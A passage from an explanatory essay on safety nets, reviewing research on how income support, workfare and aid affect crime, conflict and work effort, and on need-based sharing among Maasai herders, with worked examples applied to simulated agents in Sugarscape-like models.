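The effects also persisted as the difference in income narrowed. By 2007–2012, many people who had kept SSI at 18 had lost it for other reasons. The gap in SSI receipt between the two groups had shrunk from 45 percentage points to 14, but the gap in incarceration had stayed at about 3 points. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith think losing support in early adulthood permanently raised some people's tendency to commit crimes. A criminal record makes legal work harder to find, and the recession that began in 2007 pushed some people who had been working into crime.

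Unlike a flat payment, SSI is means-tested, and recipients lose it after more than 12 months in jail or prison, which gives them an extra reason to avoid arrest. Losing SSI could also mean losing public health insurance. The study measured charges, which miss crimes that police never solve. Not every kind of support reduces crime. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith cite randomised trials from the 1970s in which benefits for former offenders increased reoffending, probably because the payments discouraged work. Still, their study is good evidence that taking away a safety net can cause crimes committed for money.

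### Guaranteed work and insurgency in India

Insurgency is a closer comparison for fighting between Sugarscape tribes than crime by individuals, because members of armed groups attack outsiders and may gain from it. Fetzer (2020), in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?*, studied a scheme in India that guarantees rural households 100 days of work a year at the minimum wage. The scheme covered areas with a long-running Maoist insurgency.

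Farm incomes in India depend on the monsoon. In a *Non-Technical Summary* of the research, Fetzer estimated that 1% less monsoon rain reduced agricultural output by 0.45%. Before the scheme began, a poor monsoon was followed by more violence. After it began, 1% less rain raised participation by about 0.46%, farm wages no longer fell after a bad monsoon, and the link between rainfall and violence disappeared.

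Fetzer made a slightly more modest claim in an interview on SabrangIndia, saying the link had become "much weaker". The research covered ten states from 2005 to 2014. Conflict fell by up to half in the districts where farming depended most on the monsoon. The number of incidents still rose over the period, partly because reporting improved, but Fetzer thinks it would have risen more without the scheme.

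A guarantee can apparently have this effect even if it is unreliable. In 2014–15, households in the scheme averaged 40 days of work, and only 6% received the full 100. Village officials who owned farms had a reason not to offer public work when they needed labourers. The scheme was therefore poor insurance against one family's misfortune but better against a district-wide drought. It also helped people who never joined, because it stopped local wages from collapsing.

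The same guarantee also reduced domestic violence. *Domestic violence and workfare* compared districts as the scheme reached them between 2006 and 2008, and estimated that it weakened the effect of bad rains on reported domestic violence by 8% to 22%. Household members rarely attack each other for loot, so this suggests that financial stress contributes to violence directly.

*(When) Do Anti-Poverty Programs Reduce Violence?* (2014) reports a large long-run fall in Maoist violence after the scheme arrived, but overwhelmingly in districts where the state already had enough capacity to run it. A job guarantee does little if nobody can organise the work or pay the wages. Violence may even have risen in the short run, possibly because villagers began giving the police more information about insurgents.

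### When aid attracts attacks

Two programmes run by the same Philippine government department had opposite effects on violence. The first, KALAHI-CIDSS, gave villages money for small infrastructure projects, which residents chose at public meetings. Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province qualified. In *Aid Under Fire*, Crost, Felter and Johnston (2012) compared municipalities that barely qualified with ones that narrowly missed out, which should have been much alike apart from the programme.

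Municipalities near the cutoff averaged 0.078 conflict casualties a month. Qualifying for the programme added between 0.071 and 0.11 a month, roughly doubling the rate. If the effect was the same in all 184 participating municipalities, the programme caused between 470 and 720 extra casualties over three years. Most of the victims were government troops, and insurgents started most of the incidents.

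Most of the extra violence came during six months of preparation, before the programme had paid out anything, when qualifying added between 0.25 and 0.39 casualties a month. This timing suggests that the insurgents' main motive was not the money, although the average municipality received about $150,000 in each round of grants. Criminal gangs without political aims should have wanted the money too, but they did not increase their attacks.

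Crost and colleagues therefore considered sabotage. If a successful project would make the government more popular, insurgents had a reason to stop it before it started, and some municipalities did drop out during preparation. Extortion could also explain the timing, because an early attack would make a demand for money more credible. The published version, *Aid Under Fire* (2014), favours the sabotage explanation. A provider that considers only how much an attacker could steal may miss the risk of sabotage.

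Food aid gives armed groups something to steal. Lorries carry it long distances through areas that governments barely control, where militias can set up roadblocks and demand a share. Nunn and Qian (2014), in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*, cite reports that looters and armed groups took between 20% and 80% of food shipments in Somalia in the early 1990s, and that people traded the stolen food for weapons in Ethiopia. Armed groups can also take a share after delivery. In refugee camps near Goma after the 1994 Rwandan genocide, Hutu extremists taxed civilians who had received aid and used the proceeds to rebuild their militia.

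To find out whether such cases were typical, Nunn and Qian studied 125 countries from 1971 to 2006. War itself affects how much food aid a country gets, so they used changes in the American wheat harvest rather than simply comparing countries with more and less aid. The US government bought surplus wheat from farmers after good harvests and shipped much of it abroad the following year. If food aid causes conflict, conflict should increase after a good harvest, and increase more in countries that regularly receive American food.

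"US Food Aid and Civil Conflict" estimates that an extra 1,000 tonnes of food aid raised the chance of civil conflict in a given year by 0.25 percentage points. For a country with average amounts of aid and conflict, 10% more food aid would raise that chance from 17.6% to about 18.3%. The aid seemed to prolong small civil conflicts and had little effect on whether new ones started.

This estimate may be wrong. In *Revisiting the Effect of Food Aid on Conflict*, Christian and coauthor Christopher Barrett warn that trends over time can bias the method's results. Suppose American wheat harvests and conflict in regular recipient countries both happened to rise for 15 years and then fall. The method would make food aid look like a cause of conflict even if it had no effect. When they reshuffled the data and ran simulations, the method showed a link between aid and conflict even where aid had no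 effect or reduced conflict.

In a later draft, Christian and Barrett add that such trends can bias the estimate in the same direction as the problem the method was meant to solve. If donors send more food to countries at war, for example, that response may still show up in the estimate as an effect of the food. They developed the general warning further in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation* (2022). The reports of theft remain good evidence that armed groups can profit from food aid, but Nunn and Qian's figures are weak evidence that food aid prolongs wars on average.

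Other kinds of aid have also had harmful effects. Zürcher (2020) reviewed 36 cases and found that violence increased in 14. Because 21 of the 36 came from Afghanistan or Iraq, the review is better evidence about aid during those two wars than about safety nets in general.

### Does aid do better when it is hard to seize?

The second Philippine programme, Pantawid Pamilya, paid poor families about $200 to $370 a year, mainly by electronic transfer to their bank accounts. In return, parents had to send their children to school and have them vaccinated, and pregnant women had to attend health check-ups. Crost, Felter and Johnston (2014), in *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence*, analysed an experiment in which the World Bank randomly divided 130 villages into two equal groups. Families in one group could receive payments from 2009, and those in the other from 2011.

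Conflict incidents fell substantially in the villages that received payments, compared with those that had to wait. Another version of the study, *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict, and Insurgent Influence*, reports that the fall occurred in the programme's first nine months. Villages within 5 kilometres of a paid village had, if anything, slightly fewer incidents, so violence did not simply move elsewhere.

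The military's assessments showed that insurgent influence had fallen in the paid villages. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the drop in incidents, that insurgents taxed the payments and became strong enough to control a village, so the army stopped entering it and the fighting stopped. But the assessments came from one side in the conflict, and they rated 220 of the 260 yearly observations as free of insurgent influence, so the result depends on a small number of villages. Incidents were also rare before the programme, at about one per village every ten years.

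The contrast between the two programmes supports the idea that aid is safer when attackers cannot easily get at it. Insurgents had obvious targets in public meetings and building sites, but few in bank transfers. The same department ran both programmes, and they operated in similar regions. Felter told Stanford News that insurgents attack highly visible aid because they expect it to increase support for the government.

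But the programmes differed in other ways. One paid for village projects, and the other paid families, who had to meet conditions to keep receiving money. Crost and colleagues mention a government official's account of wives in Basilan province who pressed their husbands to hand in their guns because they feared the family would lose its payments if it was linked to rebels. The cash may have reduced violence partly because people had something to lose. It could also have given potential recruits a better alternative to fighting.

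India's work guarantee pays people to build infrastructure that insurgents can see and attack, yet violence fell in the long run. Visibility alone therefore does not determine whether aid provokes violence. A capable local government may protect a visible programme, and a scheme that responds to drought may matter more to villagers than a single project.

For artificial agents, a provider could prevent theft of the guarantee by issuing credits that only the recipient can spend and that vanish if another agent destroys the recipient. In Sugarscape, this would stop the payment from making poor agents more profitable to kill. However, a killer could still take food the victim had gathered itself and would still gain the victim's cell. In the earlier example, the victim had 9 units before it received any payment, so an attacker could still take 3.

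A provider could go further by withdrawing the payment from attackers. If each agent receives 2 units per step, an attacker that misses two payments loses 4 units, more than the maximum loot of 3 in Kremer-Herman and Milkowski's runs. This would often deter an attacker that planned ahead from killing, but not the greedy agents in those runs, which compare only the immediate gain from each move. The provider would also need a reliable way to identify attackers, and the payment would no longer be unconditional.

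## Who pays for the safety net, and does it invite free-riding?

Milkowski and colleagues gave their agents sugar and spice that the simulation created from nothing. Outside a simulation, someone has to supply the resources, often the same agents that the safety net protects. Those agents may then put in less effort, because they lose part of what they gather or because they can rely on the support. Greedy Sugarscape agents could not respond this way, because gathering takes them no effort.

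### Three ways to fund the same guarantee

Suppose each of ten agents gathers 4 units per round but has a one in five chance of gathering nothing. On average eight succeed and two fail. An agent needs 2 units to survive, and a provider wants to guarantee that much. It can choose between three funding rules:

- **Outside supply.** The provider brings in new resources, as in Sugarscape. A flat payment of 2 to everyone uses 20 units per round.
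- **A tax on all.** The provider takes the same share of everything that agents gather. They gather 32 units on average, so a flat payment of 2 to everyone requires a tax of 62.5%.
- **A levy above a threshold.** The provider takes a share only of what an agent gathers beyond 2 units, and tops up the agents that failed. This costs 4 units per round out of a total surplus of 16, so the levy is 25%.

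The last two columns below show how much an agent would keep if it gathered 1 unit more.

| Funding and guarantee | Successful agent ends with | Failed agent ends with | Successful agent keeps | Failed agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside supply, flat payment of 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tax on all, flat payment of 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Levy above 2, top-up floor of 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |

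The tax and the levy leave every agent with the same amount, but they discourage different agents. The tax takes most of any extra unit from everybody. Under the levy, successful agents keep three quarters of it, but a struggling agent that gathers 1 unit loses 1 unit of help.

*The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics* (2025) models a government that loses part of what it redistributes, either to administration or because taxes discourage work. If nothing were lost, the government would equalise all incomes, leaving no role for voluntary help. Because of the loss, mutual help without a central fund can be cheaper.

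### When is a contributor better off with the pool?

Take the levy, and suppose the pool saves in good rounds to cover bad ones, so that a successful agent always pays 0.5. An agent that fails with probability *q* pays when it succeeds and receives 2 units when it fails. If those 2 units are worth *v* to it at that moment, it is better off with the pool than without it when

$$qv > 0.5(1-q), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad v > \frac{0.5(1-q)}{q}$$

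For an agent with the average risk of one in five, *v* must be above 2. It gets back what it contributes on average, so it gains if 2 units are worth more to it when it is starving than when it is comfortable. An agent that fails one time in ten must value the help at more than 4.5 units, and one that fails one time in a hundred at more than 49.5, which is its surplus after eating from about 25 successful rounds. An agent that never fails has no selfish reason to want the pool. If collection wastes a fifth of the levy, each successful agent must contribute 0.625, and all these thresholds rise by a quarter.

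But an agent can be better off with the pool and still prefer not to pay. If the pool protects everyone, an agent that evades the levy saves 0.5 in each successful round and keeps its protection. In a typical round, the other seven successful agents must then pay about 0.57 each. If four of the eight evade, the remaining four must pay 1 each. This makes the pool a public goods game, so the provider has to make payment compulsory or turn away agents that didn't pay.

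### Sending the levy to neighbours

Besides paying for a guarantee, a levy can make exploitation unprofitable, provided the money goes to the right agents, as Pinheiro and Santos (2018) found in *Local Wealth Redistribution Promotes Cooperation in Multiagent Systems*.

Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings 1 and mutual defection 0. An exploiter gets *T*, which is between 1 and 2, and its victim gets 1 − *T*, which is negative. Each agent then pays a fraction α of whatever it has above a threshold θ. In the simplest case there are only two agents, and each pays its levy to the other. If they act alike, the payments cancel out. If one exploits the other, the exploiter pays α(*T* − θ) to its victim, and exploitation stops being worthwhile when

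$$\alpha > \frac{T-1}{T-\theta}$$

With *T* = 1.5 and θ = 0.5, the levy must be above 50%. At 60%, an exploiter ends with 0.9, less than the 1 it would get by cooperating. The victim ends with 0.1, more than the 0 it would get if it also defected. Unlike a top-up floor, this levy removes greed as well as fear.

The result changes if the same 60% levy goes to strangers. An exploiter still ends with 0.9, but two cooperators now pay 0.3 each and get nothing back from each other, so they end with 0.7 each. Money from strangers is the same whatever an agent does, so exploitation once again earns more than cooperation.

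Pinheiro and Santos then simulated networks of 1,000 agents with an average of four links each. Half the agents started as cooperators. Each agent played against all its neighbours, and occasionally an agent compared its result after redistribution with a neighbour's and tended to copy the neighbour if it had done better. When levies went to direct neighbours, cooperation took over in conditions where defectors had previously won. In networks where a few agents had many links, some levy rate produced full cooperation at every level of temptation. Cooperation needed higher rates where all agents had the same number of links.

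The choice of recipients mattered as much in the networks as in the two-agent case. With a levy of 90% and a threshold of 0.5, cooperation fell drastically when the money went instead to the same number of randomly chosen agents. It also fell when recipients included agents up to four links away, though this also increased the number of recipients. Whether the levy had one rate or several that rose with income made little difference.

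Local redistribution also has drawbacks. Populations could take ten times as long to settle on one strategy, especially when the levy was barely high enough to support cooperation. Nobody could opt out. Pinheiro and Santos suggest that agents would accept the levy behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, but they leave evasion to future work. Agents with many links would have the most to gain from evading, since they earn the most.

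Redistribution might even undermine cooperation if wealth makes cooperation worthwhile. *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation* (Lee, Jeong and Lee, 2026) models games whose stakes depend on the wealth of the poorer player. Agents that often cooperate grow rich together and play for high stakes, while defectors have poor neighbours and little to win from them. Cooperators can then do better than defectors even when cooperating is very costly. The model does not include a levy on the rich, but one would fall mainly on these cooperators.

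### A planner that learns to tax

Pinheiro and Santos fixed their levy in advance, and their agents could not choose how hard to work. Sielmann's *Simulating the Effect of Universal Basic Income on Social Welfare* lets both the agents and the tax authority learn from experience. The simulation extends the AI Economist, a program in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses to earn coins. Coins raise an agent's reward and labour lowers it, so an agent can learn to avoid work. Some did so during training before there was any basic income, and Sielmann changed the rules to make building easier with practice.

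A separate planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets and a basic income of up to 3 coins per tax period. It tries to maximise the agents' total coins multiplied by a measure of equality. If taxes don't cover the basic income, the planner goes into debt, which counts against the total. Agents also pay a regular fee that stands for living costs.

With the fee fixed at 2 coins, both equality and total coins were higher when the planner could pay a basic income than when it couldn't. This suggests a taxed basic income need not shrink the economy that pays for it, but the evidence is weak. Sielmann averaged 15 short runs of 100 steps each. The agents had trained with a basic income available, so removing it put them in a situation they hadn't learned to handle. Even without a basic income, the planner shared all its tax revenue equally among the agents, so the test compared a guaranteed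 payment with an uncertain one and doesn't show what would happen without redistribution.

### What the payment can buy

A guarantee's effect on work may depend less on its size than on which needs it covers. *Universal Basic Income with Time-Decaying Currency* (Yamada, 2026) simulates a basic income in a currency that loses value over time, so that people spend it instead of hoarding it. Wages and savings are in ordinary money, and nobody can exchange one currency for the other. Each agent chooses unpleasant essential work, easier work that pays less, or no work.

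The crucial setting in Yamada's simulations was the share of necessities that agents could buy with the special currency. Suppose an agent needs 10 units of goods a month and can buy 6 of them with its basic income. The other 4, such as rent and medical care, require ordinary money, so the agent must eventually work to pay for them, however large its basic income is. Essential work stayed close to its maximum when the share was low, but dropped sharply once the share passed a certain threshold. That threshold hardly depended on the size of the basic income.

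Even below the threshold, agents spent more time out of work as the special currency covered more of their needs. Yamada interprets this as a delay in starting work and building skills, although the agents in the model have no skills. Wages were also fixed. If employers could raise pay to attract agents back to essential jobs, the drop in essential work might be much smaller.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

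Free-riding is hardest to prevent when the helper cares about the recipient. In his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, the economist James Buchanan described how a helper who cannot bear to withhold aid ends up rewarding the recipient for not trying.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from Buchanan. A helper has 6 units. A recipient needs 2 and can gather 1 of them itself, but loses 0.5 points for the effort. The recipient gets 1 point for each unit it has and loses 3 for each unit it lacks. If the helper helps, it gives the recipient enough to reach 2 units. The helper is a utilitarian, so its score is the units it has left plus the recipient's points. The table gives the helper's score and then the recipient's.

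| | Recipient tries | Recipient doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 6.5, 1.5 | 6, 2 |
| **Refuse** | 3.5, −2.5 | 0, −6 |

The helper does better by helping, whether or not the recipient tries. The recipient knows this and doesn't try, because help brings it up to 2 units either way. As a result, the helper ends with 6 instead of 6.5. The helper would like to promise help only in return for effort, and the recipient would try if it believed that. But if the recipient still doesn't try, the helper scores 6 by helping and 0 by refusing, so it helps.

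Selfish helpers don't invite free-riding. In the example, a helper with a selfishness weight *s* above 0.8 always refuses to help. Its recipient then makes an effort but doesn't earn enough to live on, ending with −2.5 points, far worse off than the idle recipient of a generous helper. Losing disability payments had a similar effect on young Americans, few of whom moved into steady work.

*Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* (Dughera and Marciano, 2022) confirms that more altruistic helpers are less likely to show the "strategic courage" to refuse. It also finds that altruism alone cannot explain the different versions of the dilemma Buchanan described. A model also needs to include how much helpers dislike helping someone who gives nothing in return. In the example above, a utilitarian helper whose dislike lowered its payoff from helping by more than 6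 points would refuse an idle recipient, so its threat to refuse would be believable. The paper also shows that the dilemma is evolutionarily stable, meaning that other behaviour cannot easily displace it once it is common, so the problem can persist without some such motive.

Giving in can also attract more requests. FEE, an American free-market organisation, retells Buchanan's example of a teacher who raises one complaining student's grade and then faces more complaints. An article on ProMarket says this dilemma is common, but that the evidence is not always clear.

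### Can the design of a payment prevent free-riding?

Keeping the help small does not by itself prevent free-riding in the example. If the helper tops the recipient up to only 1 unit, a recipient that gathers 1 unit gets no help and scores −2.5, while an idle one scores −2. The recipient still has no reason to try, because it loses a unit of help for every unit it gathers.

A payment that doesn't shrink with effort removes that problem. If the helper gives 1 unit whatever happens, the recipient scores 1.5 by trying and −2 by staying idle, so it tries. The helper gets 6.5, its best result, without having to threaten anyone. With an unconditional payment of 2, trying is worthwhile only if a third unit is worth more than the 0.5 points lost to effort, and a comfortable recipient may decide that it isn't. Large unconditional payments can therefore still reduce effort by making extra income less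 valuable.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), an OpenResearch study, measured this effect among low-income adults in Texas and Illinois. A lottery assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 to receive $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household income averaged about $29,900 in the year before they enrolled.

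The larger payment reduced work moderately:

| Outcome | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|
| Share of participants in work | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Participants' working time | 1 to 2 hours a week less |
| Participants' income without the payment | about $1,800 a year less |
| Household income lost per dollar received | about 28 cents |

Partners cut their hours by about as much as participants did, so households lost more than the 16 cents per dollar that participants alone lost. Households were still about 72 cents better off for each extra dollar. If they had replaced earnings with help dollar for dollar, as the recipient does in the top-up example, they would have been no better off.

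Participants used much of the extra time for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of their jobs and could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. More people were interested in starting a business, but the number who started one did not clearly rise. Participants felt better in the first year, but the effect was gone by the second.

*With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, from the American policy institute CBPP, gives a more favourable reading of the same study. Participants in their 20s worked almost two hours less a week and spent most of that time on education, while the study detected no effect on employment among those aged 30 to 40. Vivalt and colleagues also consider it plausible that younger people worked less in order to study. But most of their estimates for education were too uncertain to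 distinguish from no effect, and they warn against relying on results for subgroups.

It is less clear whether smaller payments avoid the loss of work. Trials that paid mothers $333 a month, or residents of Chelsea, Massachusetts, $400 a month, found no significant effect on employment. A programme in Compton, California, that paid an average of $450 a month found moderate falls in other income. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, reviews 30 randomised trials with published employment results. Across all 30, employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but in the four trials with at least 500 recipients it fell by 3.2 points. The larger trials deserve more weight because many of the others were small and lost touch with many participants.

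Limits set in advance can also encourage effort, if recipients believe them. OpenResearch participants knew that the payments would stop after three years. The effect on work grew during the study, but towards the end recipients searched harder for jobs and the employment gap began to close. After the payments stopped, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. That fits the idea that a deadline restores effort, but a guarantee that expires also stops protecting people who still need it.

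Software may keep to a limit more easily than people do. A provider could publish a payment rule that it cannot alter, much as Brafman and Tennenholtz proposed for robots that punish cheating. A desperate agent then could not persuade the provider to exceed the limit. But if the rule had no exceptions, the provider would also have to refuse an agent that tried hard and had bad luck.

The OpenResearch results are reassuring about the behaviour of recipients, especially since income fell less among people who started below the poverty line. They are less informative about a safety net that has to fund itself, because non-profit organisations supplied the money and participants weren't taxed for it. If successful agents in the ten-agent example gathered 5% less, similar to the fall in income in the study, the tax needed to give everyone 2 units would rise from 62.5% to about 66%. Agents would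 then keep even less of each extra unit, which might discourage them further.

### When more cooperation lowers total welfare

A provider could try to avoid free-riding by paying only agents that cooperate. That may produce more cooperation than a flat payment, but the extra cooperation can be worth less than it costs.

Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, modelled an institution that rewards cooperators or punishes defectors. They measured welfare as the agents' total payoff minus the institution's spending. Each player earned 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. In one case, where each unit the institution spent gave a cooperator only 0.7 units, welfare was highest with a reward of about 1.2, although only about half the population cooperated at that level.

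It can be better to stop there because a reward of 2 costs the institution about 2.86 per cooperator, so 0.86 is lost each time. If everyone cooperated, each agent would produce 1 unit of value, but only 0.14 would remain after that loss. A larger reward could make welfare negative even with everyone cooperating.

Han and colleagues found that equally strong and equally expensive rewards and punishments produced the same amount of cooperation, but rewards produced positive welfare in many more cases. The money spent on a reward goes to someone, whereas a punishment costs both the institution and the defector.

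Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) proved in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* that an institution should spend either nothing or close to the amount that just cancels the advantage of defecting. In one of their examples, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2, and each unit of spending delivers 0.8 units of reward. With 100 agents, defecting has an advantage of about 1.02, so cancelling it takes 1.02/0.8, or roughly 1.28 per cooperator. If agents respond only weakly to payoffs, the institution should spend nothing. For punishment, the best amount was often zero unless the benefit of cooperation was very large compared with its cost.

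Paying cooperators may not help them. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) compares subsidies for plain cooperators with subsidies for cooperators that also reward or punish others. The first kind left total welfare unchanged or lowered it, because defectors exploited the plain cooperators. Insurance for cooperators could have the same weakness, since it helps exploited agents survive and so lets others keep exploiting them.

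The measure of a policy in these models is the sum of all payoffs, which can make a safety net look worse than it is. If the ten-agent pool loses a fifth of its levy, it collects 5 units and delivers 4, so the total falls from 32 units to 31. The pool then counts as a loss, even though it keeps two agents alive in a typical round. Han and colleagues accept that a fairer distribution can be worth a lower total. For a safety net, the total should at least give more weight to a unit that prevents starvation than to a unit that a comfortable agent gives up.

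## Can agents run a safety net themselves?

Maasai herders in East Africa protect each other from ruin through need-based transfers, which they run themselves without a central provider, a levy or a written contract. Researchers have studied this custom with simulations, laboratory games and fieldwork. It seems to work best when misfortunes strike at random, members can see what others own, and nearly everyone gives when asked.

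### Gifts and debts

The Maasai call the custom *osotua*, which means "umbilical cord". Osotua partners may ask each other for livestock, but only when they are in need and only for as much as they need. A partner who is asked should give if they can do so without endangering their own survival. The gift creates no debt, and *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) reports that it is improper even to talk of payment. If one partner is always unluckier than the other, help may flow in one direction indefinitely.

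The same herders also lend animals under rules they call *esile*, or "debt". A borrower must return an animal at least as valuable as the one received, and the borrower's heirs inherit any unpaid debt. A lender can forgive the debt, but may then address the borrower as *Pasile*, "one whose debt I have forgiven", as a mild public reproach.

*Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game* (Cronk, Aktipis and colleagues, 2019) reports that herders turn to osotua partners after a serious loss, such as an outbreak of cattle disease, and take out loans for specific wants, such as an animal of a particular colour for a ceremony. Prospective osotua partners exchange small gifts for years before committing, and their children are supposed to continue the relationship after the partners die.

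### Two herders and two bad years

Aktipis and colleagues compared the two systems in a simulation with two herders, who each support a household of about six and start with 70 animals. Herds grow by an average of 3.4% a year, up to 600 animals, and a household needs at least 64 to be viable. Lightner, Pisor and Hagen (2023), in *In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need*, rebuilt an earlier version of the model and described its other rules. Each year, a herd has a 10% chance of a disaster that kills about 30% of it. A herder whose herd is below 64 for two years in a row drops out.

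These herders have little margin for loss, because growth adds 3.4% a year to a herd and disasters remove an average of 3%. A herd needs about 91 animals to survive an average disaster with 64 left, and a herd of 70 takes eight years without a disaster to reach 91.

Suppose that, some years into a run, herder A has 71 animals and herder B has 90. Disaster then strikes A two years in a row. Under the need-based rule, with numbers rounded to whole animals, their herds change as follows:

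| | A's herd | B's herd |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 71 | 90 |
| A year's growth | 73 | 93 |
| A loses 30% | 51 | 93 |
| A asks for 13 and B gives 13 | 64 | 80 |
| Another year's growth | 66 | 83 |
| A loses 30% again | 46 | 83 |
| A asks for 18 and B gives 18 | 64 | 65 |

Without the first gift, A's 51 animals would have grown to only 53 by the following year, and A would have dropped out even without another disaster.

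Under the debt-based rule, A can still get 13 animals after the first disaster if B's credit limit allows it. But A repays them only when it can do so and still have 64, so it needs 77, which takes six years of uninterrupted growth. B grants no new request until the debt is repaid. When the second disaster leaves A with 46 animals, B keeps all 83 of its own and A drops out a year later. The chance of at least one more disaster within six years is 47%.

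B has 18 more animals under the debt-based rule than under the need-based one, but no one left to ask for help. A selfish herder might therefore give animals to keep a partner who can help it later. The same concern for the future sustains cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but here a refusal can end the relationship by ruining the partner.

### How the pairs fared

Aktipis and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of each kind of pair. The table shows the share of herders still viable after 50 years, the correlation between how long the two partners lasted, and the Gini coefficient of wealth, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything.

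| Pair | Viable after 50 years | Correlation | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both need-based | 30% | 0.54 | 0.418 |
| One of each | need-based 23%, debt-based 29.5% | 0.45 | not given |
| Both debt-based | 25% | 0.40 | 0.516 |
| No exchange | not given | −0.01 | 0.576 |

A higher correlation between partners' fates means they shared more of their risk. Without exchange, the two herders' fates were unrelated. Need-based giving produced the highest correlation, the longest survival and the least inequality.

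Even so, 70% of herders in the best pairs had dropped out within 50 years. Gifts only move animals between herds, whereas the basic income in Sugarscape added new food at every step.

The advantage over debt also depended on how severe and frequent disasters were. It was clearest when disasters killed 20% to 30% of a herd and struck in 5% to 10% of years. Under either rule, everyone survived if disasters were very mild or rare, and nobody survived if they were severe or frequent enough.

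Reliable giving also mattered. Aktipis and colleagues varied how often herders gave when they were asked and able. Each rule consistently did better than no exchange only when herders gave at least 80% of the time. Below that level, the need-based rule had no advantage over the debt-based one. A society can therefore tolerate some refusals, but a custom is of little use if half the members ignore it.

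The need-based rule is also much easier to follow. A herder only has to compare its own herd with the threshold, while a lender has to remember who owes what, for how long, and whether they can still be expected to repay. Keeping accounts makes more sense when needs are predictable. If one person always needs help on Tuesdays and another on Fridays, they can take turns. Cronk and colleagues describe ranchers in Arizona and New Mexico who use both systems. They trade labour for routine jobs such as branding cattle and expect equal help in return, but when someone gets injured, the neighbours help without keeping count.

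### Is need-based giving the dominant choice?

Aktipis and colleagues call the need-based strategy "dominant" and also compare the choice between the two rules to a stag hunt. These descriptions conflict. A dominant strategy is the best choice whatever the other player does, and a stag hunt has none. The payoffs, which Cronk and colleagues reprint, are the percentages of herders still viable after 50 years (own figure first):

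| | Partner gives by need | Partner keeps accounts |
|---|---|---|
| **Give by need** | 30, 30 | 23, 29.5 |
| **Keep accounts** | 29.5, 23 | 25, 25 |

A herder does better by giving according to need if its partner does the same (30 against 29.5), and by keeping accounts if its partner keeps accounts (25 against 23). Need-based giving is therefore not a dominant strategy, and the situation resembles a stag hunt. Either rule is stable once both partners follow it, but both survive longer when they give by need.

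This stag hunt is a demanding one. If the partner gives by need with probability *p*, doing the same is worthwhile only when

$$30p + 23(1-p) \ge 29.5p + 25(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge 0.8$$

A herder that is less than 80% sure its partner will be generous should keep accounts. The threshold is high because a generous herder loses 2 points if its partner keeps accounts and gains only half a point if its partner is also generous.

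That half point is also small enough that chance could easily produce it with 10,000 runs per pairing. If the true survival rate for account-keepers with generous partners were slightly above 30%, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a selfish herder would keep accounts whatever its partner did. The evidence that pairs do best when both give by need is much stronger than the evidence that a selfish herder would stick to that rule.

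In mixed pairs, where one herder was generous and the other kept accounts, an average of 26.25% of herders were still viable after 50 years, slightly more than the 25% in pairs of account-keepers. But the generous herders did worse than any others in the table, while their partners did almost as well as herders in pairs where both were generous.

### Teaching people to give by need

Partners in a stag hunt can switch to the better rule if each knows it and knows that the other knows it too. Cronk and colleagues tested whether a short text could move people towards need-based giving. They had 198 Rutgers University students play a computer game in anonymous pairs. Each player managed a stock of resources that grew naturally and suffered random shocks. In each period, players could harvest some of their stock for money, ask their partner for help and respond to requests. They earned $1 for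 every 15 units they harvested, plus $5 for turning up. A player whose stock stayed below a threshold for three periods in a row was out of the game.

Everyone played four rounds of 20 periods, with a new partner each round, and could see their partner's stock. Forty players received no text. The other 158 first read about either osotua or a similar custom of sharing hay among ranchers in Nevada, and knew they would take a quiz on it afterwards. For half of these readers, the game also had a matching name, such as "The Osotua Game". Results did not differ significantly between the versions, so the analysis combined all the readers.

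The next table compares readers with non-readers. An effect size of 0.5 means that the averages differed by half a standard deviation.

| Behaviour | Effect size | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount given | 0.65 | Yes |
| Requests granted | 0.60 | Yes |
| Giving again before repayment | 0.46 | Yes |
| Gap between amounts given and received | 0.45 | Only without correction for multiple tests |
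| Asking again before repaying | 0.44 | Yes |
| Number of requests | 0.13 | No |
| Average amount requested | 0.13 | No |

The texts made people more willing to give and less concerned about repayment, but had no detectable effect on how long players survived. More than half of the players lasted all 80 periods, so there was little room for improvement. The experiment therefore shows that people readily adopt need-based giving, but it does not show that this giving protected them.

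The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of common knowledge. Both partners in a pair always received the same treatment, so nobody with a text played against somebody without one. Readers may have given more because they expected their partners to do the same, because they found the custom admirable, or because they guessed what the experimenters wanted. Cronk and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an earlier game in which players did best if everyone made a high effort. Coordination collapsed when the players had no shared advice, but stayed high when the experimenter read advice aloud to all of them.

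Software agents could learn such a rule from their designers instead of a text. But the designers would still need to assure each other that the agents followed it, and with the herders' payoffs, they would need to be at least 80% sure.

### Two ways to cheat

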